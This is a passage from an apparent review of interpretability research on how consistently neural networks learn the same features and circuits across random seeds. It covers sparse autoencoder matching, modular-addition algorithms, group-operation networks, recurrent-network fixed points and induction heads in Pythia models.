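This theory offers a more hopeful interpretation of the falling percentages than Paulo and Belrose's view that SAEs diverge as they grow. The counts suggest that larger SAEs have more features in common across seeds, but that the number of features they don't share grows faster. That would also explain why so many features appeared in only one of nine SAEs, since rare features would be harder to find.

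The theory's proofs assume that small groups of features can't cancel out, so they don't cover arrangements such as three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, which add up to zero. The theory therefore offers little evidence about crowded regions like the ones in the artificial data. Common, well-separated features could be recoverable, as Peng and colleagues argue, even if crowded features in the same model remain ambiguous.

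Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference SAEs did.

The features took longer to stabilize. For one type of TopK SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 percent of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 28.9 percent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28.4 and 47.3 percent. Two SAEs can therefore perform almost equally well with mostly different features.

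These figures probably don't include the effect of changing the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if dictionaries of 16,384 or more features had been initialised separately, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. SAEs trained from different seeds might match even less well. To judge how much of the gap comes from having less data, one would also need to know how well two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds match.

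Paulo and Belrose learned of a similar complication in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. These SAEs all started from the same seed, which may have helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

### Why the percentages aren't directly comparable

The figures for SAEs with different seeds come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules:

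| Study | Model | Features in each SAE | Requirement for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Same partner by encoder and decoder; both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder; both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | One-to-one; decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
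| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |

The GPT-2 SAEs had an eighth as many features as the Llama SAEs, and the rule for a match was easier to satisfy, so this table doesn't show that GPT-2 has more reproducible features than Llama.

The share of features counted as recurring can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. For the TopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the same partner for 66.6 percent of features. Only 2.2 percent of features also had both cosine similarities at or above 0.7. The higher figure is a poor measure of recurrence because some of the agreed partners had little in common. For example, one pair matched a feature for the word "average" in mathematical or statistical text with a feature for mathematical formatting and code.

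The number of matches can also depend on whether opposite directions count as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine, so they do count. In the example with three vectors in a plane, each vector in one set is the opposite of a vector in the other, so this rule would raise the number of matches from none to all three. Keeping the sign makes more sense for SAEs, because feature strengths can't be negative and an SAE therefore can't use one direction to represent its opposite.

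By contrast, requiring one-to-one partners makes little difference to which features count as matched. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour rule with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by almost 98 percent.

Dictionary size affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) reports one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, which divided the text roughly into letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A match between two small dictionaries might therefore show only that both contain the broad feature, and two larger dictionaries could still divide it differently.

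Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Gerasimov and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the percentages for every type of SAE but left the types in much the same order.

### Comparing features between models

Researchers usually match features between separately trained models the same way they match units, by correlating their activity on the same text, because the models' activation spaces may be rotated relative to each other or differ in size.

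Bricken and colleagues compared their features with those from other dictionaries and models and concluded that features are universal. They also checked whether the features came from training or from patterns in the text. They trained an SAE on a one-layer language model whose weights they had shuffled, and found many single-token features but few other interpretable ones. Similar single-token features are therefore weaker evidence that two models have learned the same things than similar features for more abstract properties.

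Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features are also arranged alike in different models. They compared pairs of models such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or two generations of Google's Gemma. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly, then tested whether the paired features had similar spatial relationships, using measures that rotation doesn't affect. One was a form of canonical correlation analysis, which neuroscientists have used to align monkeys' brain activity. Another compared the distances between features.

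In the models' middle layers, the correlated pairs scored much higher than random pairings. This is good evidence that some features have similar arrangements, but it doesn't show what share of all features do, because Lan and colleagues had already selected pairs that seemed to have similar meanings. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or spaces, and kept only those that shared at least one keyword among their five strongest tokens.

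Peng and colleagues counted matching features between the SAEs of two embedding models, Gemini's and Nemotron's. Each SAE has 131,072 features. About 11,000 (8 percent) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) with at least 0.5.

Neither figure measures how different the models are, because two SAEs on the same model would also differ. A better experiment would train two SAEs on each model and use the same matching rule for every comparison. Suppose SAEs on the same model shared 55 percent of their features. If SAEs on different models shared 50 percent, most of the mismatch would come from the SAEs. If they shared 10 percent, most of it would come from the models, or from differences in how well the SAEs captured them.

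### Training one dictionary on several models

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training one dictionary on several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a network of this kind called a crosscoder. For models A and B, it uses one set of feature strengths but gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

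$$x^A\approx b^A+\sum_j f_jd_j^A,\qquad x^B\approx b^B+\sum_j f_jd_j^B.$$

The lengths of a feature's two directions, one in each model, indicate which model uses the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares stages of a language model's training, calculates the length in one model as a share of the total. A feature with lengths of 0.5 and 0.5 is shared equally, while one with lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 belongs mostly to the first model.

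Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features belonging to only one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. The number of these features is therefore an unreliable measure of how many concepts only one model has learned.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach by using one set of features for all the models. For each batch of data, a randomly chosen model supplies the feature strengths, and the SAE uses them to reconstruct every model's activations.

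In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (September 2026) applied a joint dictionary to four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with roughly a billion weights. During half of the training they selected the active features using all the models together, and during the other half using one model alone. The joint dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate SAEs did.

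When 128 features were selected separately for each model on a piece of text, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. The correlations between the models' feature strengths were 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs matched after training. So separate SAEs can miss much of what the models have in common.

But joint training encourages this agreement. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's feature strengths. Their results show that the four models can share a set of features with little loss, but not that separately trained SAEs would learn the same set.

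A further test partly addresses this problem. The team trained the dictionary on three models, fixed its features, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, this explained 97.9 percent as much of the fourth model's variance as an SAE trained on that model alone. This is stronger evidence of shared content because the dictionary could not have adapted to the fourth model, although the new encoder still learned to select the same features as the other models.

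The four models differ in design and tokenizer as well as in their starting weights. Agreement between them is therefore stronger evidence that features recur than agreement between two seeds would be, but disagreement could come from any of these differences. Three SharedSAE runs with different dictionary seeds had almost identical explained variance, but this is not evidence that they learned the same features, since SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different ones.

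Features with the same meaning may function differently in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each shared feature reflected a model's input and how strongly it influenced the output. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. Strengthening the same feature pushed every model towards the same concept, but the effect on the fluency of the text varied between models.

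## Algorithms learned by small networks from different seeds

Matching features between large models is hard partly because nobody has a list of the features they should contain. Researchers have such a list for some small networks. They train these networks on a mathematical task with a limited number of possible inputs, work out what the weights do and check their explanation against every input. Networks trained on these tasks from different seeds mostly share a general method but carry it out with different parts. Researchers disagree about whether some of the differences amount to different algorithms.

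### Addition on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means dividing their sum by $p$ and keeping the remainder. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1. A network trained on this task receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so it has to learn from examples how they are related.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added modulo 113. As Chughtai and colleagues explain, the network turned each number into waves. Let $w=2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the wave's frequency. The number $a$ becomes the pair $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, which is a point on a circle. The network then finds the point for $a+b$ from two standard identities:

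$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The remainder takes care of itself, because adding $p$ to a number moves it through $k$ full turns and back to the same point. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

If $p$ is prime, this score reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct answer.

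Take $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and $k=1$. The number 3 becomes $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$ and 5 becomes $(-0.22,\ -0.97)$. The identities give about $(0.62,\ 0.78)$, which is the point for 1. The scores for each answer are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
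| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Networks therefore usually add the scores from several frequencies.

### What a seed can change

The frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same scores, so a network adding modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies available. If it uses five, the number of possible sets is

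$$\binom{56}{5}=3{,}819{,}816.$$

If every set of frequencies were equally likely, two seeds would have 0.45 frequencies in common on average, and none about 61 percent of the time.

Every frequency should be about equally likely. Doubling all the numbers modulo 113 relabels them without changing which sums are correct, but it turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2. Other multipliers turn any frequency into any other. Random starting weights favour no labelling, so they favour no frequency either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also proves that a network can add modulo an odd prime using any nonzero frequencies, if it has enough hidden units and the waves start at random points in their cycles.

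A network needs surprisingly few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how many are enough. By this formula, six random frequencies give at least a 90 percent chance that the correct answer modulo 113 will always lead every other answer by more than 0.6. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough for a slightly larger lead.

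How many frequencies a network learns also depends on its design. Networks that learn their own encoding of the inputs typically use a handful. But McCracken and colleagues confirm earlier findings that networks with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number learn all the available frequencies, so the set of frequencies doesn't vary with the seed. Strong universality, at least for frequencies, could therefore fail for one design and hold for another on the same task.

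*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained from different seeds to add modulo 31. The scores for all the answers had a correlation of 0.446 between seeds. Two networks that used only the trigonometric method and had no frequency in common would have a correlation of zero, so these networks probably shared some frequencies. Changing the rule that adjusts the weights during training made no clear difference, since correlations between networks trained with different rules ranged from 0.427 to 0.467.

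### Networks that combine rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members, where every step can be undone. Another group, $S_5$, contains the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another, and the order matters.

A representation of a group assigns each member a matrix (a square table of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, from which all its others can be built. $S_5$ has six besides the trivial one. Its sign representation assigns +1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Its standard representation uses four-by-four matrices.

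Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices to combine group members. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This total is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$. The trigonometric method is therefore a special case, and each frequency is a representation.

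The team first decoded one network trained on $S_5$. Of its 128 hidden units, 7 handled the sign representation, 119 the standard one, and 2 never fired. Keeping only the part of the scores that the two representations predicted reduced the network's error. Removing the standard representation's part made it worse than guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained two designs of network on seven groups, with four seeds for each. The same description fitted all of the networks, but the representations they learned varied. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality.

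The networks' representations differed even when the data and design were identical, which is convincing evidence against strong universality. Weak universality is less certain, because it depends on the team having described the shared method correctly.

### A disputed description of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and found no evidence that networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They found units that respond to sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

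The two inputs to a unit cancel if the correct answer belongs to the unit's set. If it doesn't, the unit fires and lowers the scores of the answers in the set relative to the rest. If a network has a unit for each of the 25 pairings of an object with a place, no unit lowers the correct answer's score. Every other answer puts some object in the wrong place, so at least one unit lowers its score. Units like these also produce scores that correlate with those of the matrix method, so the correlation is weak evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

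Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Both earlier descriptions of individual units held in every network, but neither explained how the units worked together. Wu and colleagues found that each representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors, and that the network has at least one unit for each pair of these vectors.

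To test this explanation, they used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network in less time than it would take to try every input. They found no departure from the explanation in 55 of the networks, and for these the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7 percent. Many of the others lacked units for some pairs or combined the vectors inconsistently. The coset description gave a guaranteed accuracy of zero for every network. This suggests that the description leaves out something important, although a loose proof can also fail when the description is true.

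A coarse description of single units therefore fit all 100 seeds, but a more detailed account of the circuit fit only about half. A study with four seeds per group could easily have missed this.

The new account also makes the choice of representation look less arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. In Wu and colleagues' account, the standard one needs at least $5^2=25$ units and the other needs $10^2=100$. Across the 50 seeds, the fewer vectors a representation needs at minimum, the more often networks learned it. This makes it possible to predict which representations will be common, though not what a network with a particular seed will learn. Researchers still build on the matrix account. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), for instance, extends it to multiplication tasks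 that don't form a group.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on a circle may still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and distinguished two algorithms. The "clock" is the trigonometric method, which adds angles as one adds hours on a clock face. It has to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, a mechanism that lets each token take in information from others in amounts that depend on their content.

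The "pizza" algorithm starts by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. The pair in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs of numbers with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ordinary units can supply one, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$.

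The factor in front of the brackets changes the scores to approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The pizza's scores therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are, but the clock's don't. Three pairs that all add up to 1 modulo 7 show the effect at frequency 1:

| Inputs | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
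| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm is less reliable when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and a small error can move it into the wrong slice. Using several frequencies helps, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one frequency in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three frequencies its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while a clock network with three got every sum right.

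Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer could use attention to see when each algorithm appears. Networks with little attention learned the pizza algorithm, and above a sharp threshold they learned the clock algorithm instead. This threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others. The algorithm therefore depended largely on the network's design and settings, although they say that the starting weights can matter too.

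The two algorithms don't account for every network. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task passed the team's test for circular encoding, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The team left the rest largely unexplained. The test was strict, and some networks may have failed only because they mixed waves of different frequencies in the directions tested.

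### One abstract algorithm or two concrete ones

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For instance, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 14 is in both sets.

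A prime modulus has no such sets, but waves produce approximate ones. In the earlier table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only the correct answer, 1, is in both sets.

The team tested networks with one to four layers and a wide range of settings. In the first layer, the input to almost every unit was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Many networks kept perfect accuracy when the team replaced their units with idealised versions. As the formula predicted, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

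These results are good evidence that the clock and pizza circuits share a method, but they don't show that the circuits are the same in detail. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that leaves the implementation open. They liken the two circuits to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Their claim is a form of weak universality, with the advantage that they state the shared principle precisely enough to test.

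A December 2025 paper with several of the same authors makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that transformers with and without learned attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They start from the same description of a unit's input,

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi'),$$

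where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ set the starting points of the two waves. If these are equal in every unit, the units together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle. Their activity then forms a disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. If the starting points are unrelated, the units keep the two positions separate and their activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because one can flatten the torus into the disc, the team regards both shapes as members of one family.

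They examined hundreds of networks, including a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each of those two, they looked at one frequency and found that two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to the first layer's units. Both networks formed a disc. Tori appeared in a simpler design that received the two inputs side by side.

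This shows that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but not that they compute in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in their appendix that transformers with and without learned attention differ on one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures whether changing the first input's encoding affects the scores in the same way as changing the second's. They rated this difference as "very strong" and the difference in the units' starting points as subtle. They also found that a few units in the networks with learned attention responded to a wave in $a+b$, which requires some of the multiplication that defines the clock.

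Another of Zhong and colleagues' tests measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. They class a network as a pizza if its value is below 0.6. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for every network tested. But torus networks also have high values, so the result doesn't prove that the tested networks used the clock.

Whether two seeds have learned the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes. For a transformer trained to add modulo a prime, the evidence suggests how much one could predict about a new seed:

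| Property of the new network | How predictable it is |
|---|---|
| It encodes numbers as waves | Very likely in the designs tested |
| Its scores depend on the distance between the inputs | Often predictable from the width and use of attention |
| How many frequencies it uses | Roughly predictable from the design and modulus |
| Which frequencies it uses | Unpredictable, unless it uses them all |
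| Which unit handles which frequency | Unpredictable |

### Recurrent networks and their fixed points

A recurrent network receives its input over time and feeds its activity back into itself, so its state at each moment depends on its previous state. Neuroscientists train such networks as models of brain circuits. To explain how one works, they often look for its fixed points, which are states that do not change while the input is constant.

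Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of design and settings. In one task, three inputs occasionally sent a signal of +1 or −1, and the network had to remember the latest signal from each. A typical network had a stable fixed point for each of the $2^3=8$ combinations of remembered values, arranged like the corners of a cube. When a new signal arrived, unstable points between the corners directed the network's activity to the correct corner.

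When the team compared the networks using CKA and a form of canonical correlation analysis, the similarity scores depended heavily on the networks' design. On another task, some trained networks scored as more similar to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different activation function. The team then started each memory network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where its activity went. The resulting maps of fixed points were very similar across designs.

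This agreement is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The team discarded fewer than 10 percent of the networks, those with an unusual number of fixed points, but these may have been the ones that worked most differently. When the task was to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another, all designs stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but the arrangement of that line varied with the function that the units applied. Networks that share such a line could also differ in how evidence reaches it, as Pagan and colleagues' rats did.

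Other studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, but that these solutions fell into a handful of types. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes large differences among thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to switch between rhythms developed different structures depending on their starting weights, though in every run the units that produced one rhythm stayed largely independent of those that produced the others. It compares this variety to degeneracy in biological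 circuits such as the crab's stomach ganglion.

### How training limits the variety of solutions

Some agreement between seeds may come from the training procedure, because the task itself allows many more solutions. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a network that must reproduce a number after a delay. One solution holds the number in a single lasting pattern of activity. Another passes it along a chain of patterns, with little activity until the signal grows just before the network must respond.

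Qian and Pehlevan looked for the networks that minimised

$$\text{total activity}+\lambda\times(\text{total squared weights}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large weights. A large penalty favours the single lasting pattern, and a small one favours long chains. In a simplified calculation, the best length for a chain is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so doubling it requires a penalty one-sixteenth as large. Chains also amplify noise, so a network that has to withstand noise can't save as much activity. Ordinary training from small starting weights leads to the single lasting pattern. Seeds might therefore agree on it even though the chain also solves the task.

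*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a more direct way to find solutions that ordinary training misses. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each one if its activity is too easy to predict from that of earlier networks. On several standard neuroscience tasks, the new networks stored information in changing patterns of activity instead of fixed points. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions absent from their training. Finding the same fixed points in thousands of ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence that a task requires them, or that an animal's brain uses them.

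### Exact structure in the tasks

The experiments on modular addition and groups depend on mathematical structure that natural data may lack. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, and group theory supplies a complete list of representations. Nobody has such a list for English text or photographs. Chughtai and colleagues hope that real tasks also have a "periodic table" of features that networks draw from, but their experiments can't show whether one exists.

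The same structure may make networks from different seeds differ more than they would on natural data. When a network adds modulo a prime, every frequency is equally useful, so which ones it learns depends only on chance. The representations of $S_5$ differ in how many units they need, and networks tend to learn those that need fewer. Features of text differ much more in how common and useful they are, which could lead networks from different seeds to learn the same important ones. In GPT-2, removing the SAE features that recurred most reliably did the most damage. But natural tasks may also allow many methods that mathematicians have not listed, which would give networks more ways to differ.

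## Attention heads and circuits in separately trained language models

Researchers understand a few parts of language models well enough to look for them in every new model. The best known are attention heads that help a model repeat text from earlier in a passage. When researchers train a language model again, these heads appear at about the same point in training, though often in a different layer. Whole circuits are harder to compare because the usual search methods can find very different circuits in the same network.

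### Attention heads and the induction circuit

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to these weights. Researchers say a head attends to the tokens that receive most of the weight. Heads in later layers can use what earlier heads added to the residual stream, so two heads can form a circuit.

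The induction circuit has two parts, a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head. Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later. The previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one, so the representation of "Dursley" includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and makes it a more likely prediction. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

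*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provided the first broad evidence that this circuit recurs. The researchers followed 34 transformers of various sizes and designs through training. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the input and made the model more likely to predict that token next.

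In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Before this period, their average loss (a measure of prediction error) fell by less than 0.15 between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Afterwards it fell by about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. As expected, one-layer models never developed induction heads, since the circuit needs two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could do both steps, one-layer models improved in the same way.

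The new heads also changed specific predictions. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

In small models without hidden units, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this use of context. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. They showed that some head in each model behaves this way, but not which other features of the circuit stay the same when a model is trained again.

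### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Sean Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (September 2025). He borrowed the approach from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells by their gene expression, activity and connections.

| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
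|---|---|
| Function | Some part of each model does the same job |
| Timing | The parts form at the same point in training |
| Position | The parts are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relations | The parts connect to other parts in the same way |
| Place in weight space | The parts' weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

As with stereotypy in animals, two circuits can correspond in some ways but not others. Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling them the same, and treats other similarities as further evidence. Induction heads do well by this standard, because models of different sizes have heads with the same function, timing in training, relations to other components and approximate depth.

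Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour alone, so a connection to a previous-token head can count as separate evidence. This avoids the circularity of B11 and PRN in the pond snail.

### Nine seeds at four sizes

Trott tested timing and position on heads that attend to the preceding token. The models came from Pythia, whose developers released nine training runs with different seeds at each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Trott gave all 36 models ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 stages of their training. Let $s_2, s_3, \dots, s_n$ be the shares of its weight that a head gives to the token just before, at each token of a sentence after the first. The head's score for the sentence is their average:

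$$\frac{s_2+s_3+\dots+s_n}{n-1}.$$ A head that gave the preceding token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence would score 0.8.

The highest score in each model followed nearly the same course. It stayed low at first, then rose sharply between steps 512 and 2,000, after about 1 to 4 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step, ignoring size and seed, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the models' highest scores ($R^2 = 0.95$). Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

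This is good evidence that the timing recurs, but the high $R^2$ makes the agreement look more exact than it is. Curves that all start low and end high will share much of their variation even if they rise at somewhat different times. Most of the early stages Trott examined were twice as far into training as the one before, so the study could not time the rise precisely. Larger models may have higher peaks partly because they have more heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so the larger model's best score is chosen from 16 times as many heads.

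The heads' position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their position varied even more between models of different sizes. Trott could therefore predict when such a head would appear but not exactly where.

The study measured the heads' attention patterns, not their effect on the models' output. A head can attend strongly to the preceding token without contributing much to the prediction. As Trott acknowledges, the experiment therefore does not establish that heads correspond in function across models. It also did not test whether they correspond in their relations or their place in weight space.

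### Heads that help to distinguish word meanings

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (November 2025), Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested whether particular heads matter, though not across seeds. They compared the model's representations of the word in pairs of sentences and checked how well the distance between them predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

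In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended from the noun to the adjective, and did so more strongly as the model's performance improved. When Rivière and Trott disabled these heads' control over where they attended, performance fell more than when they did the same to two other heads in that layer. Disabling selected heads in Pythia-410M had an effect about 30 times smaller, perhaps because many of its heads have overlapping functions.

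They then examined the nine seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, attention to the adjective increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Each layer has four heads in an arbitrary order, so two seeds would have this head in the same layer and with the same number only about one time in eight:

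$$\frac12\times\frac14=\frac18.$$

This result is not fully independent of Trott's earlier one, because both studies used the same nine seeds. The adjective in the test sentences always comes just before the noun, so any head that attends to the preceding token will score well. When the researchers inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the main model attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to the adjective. The two studies may have found some of the same heads, and nobody disabled those heads in the other seeds to see whether they matter there too.

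Rivière and Trott compare the variation between seeds to the simulated lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues, in which different settings produce nearly the same rhythm. The comparison is reasonable but may overstate how much the seeds differ. A head in layer 4 could work the same way as one in layer 3, whereas the simulated circuits had synapses of very different strengths.

### Four seeds of a very small model

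In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a two-layer model with 3 million weights and 16 heads. They estimated how each head affects the prediction of a particular token from the effects of small changes to the head's weights. A head supports the prediction if the changes that make the model worse overall also make that token less likely, and opposes it if those changes make the token more likely.

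Each token in its context therefore has a list of 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues turned these lists into a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar lists close together. Different heads handled induction in different seeds, but the maps looked very similar, with the same kinds of token in similar places. They also report earlier work in which the same measure identified the induction circuit's heads in all four seeds. Researchers can thus identify these heads in each seed by what they affect, even though their index numbers change.

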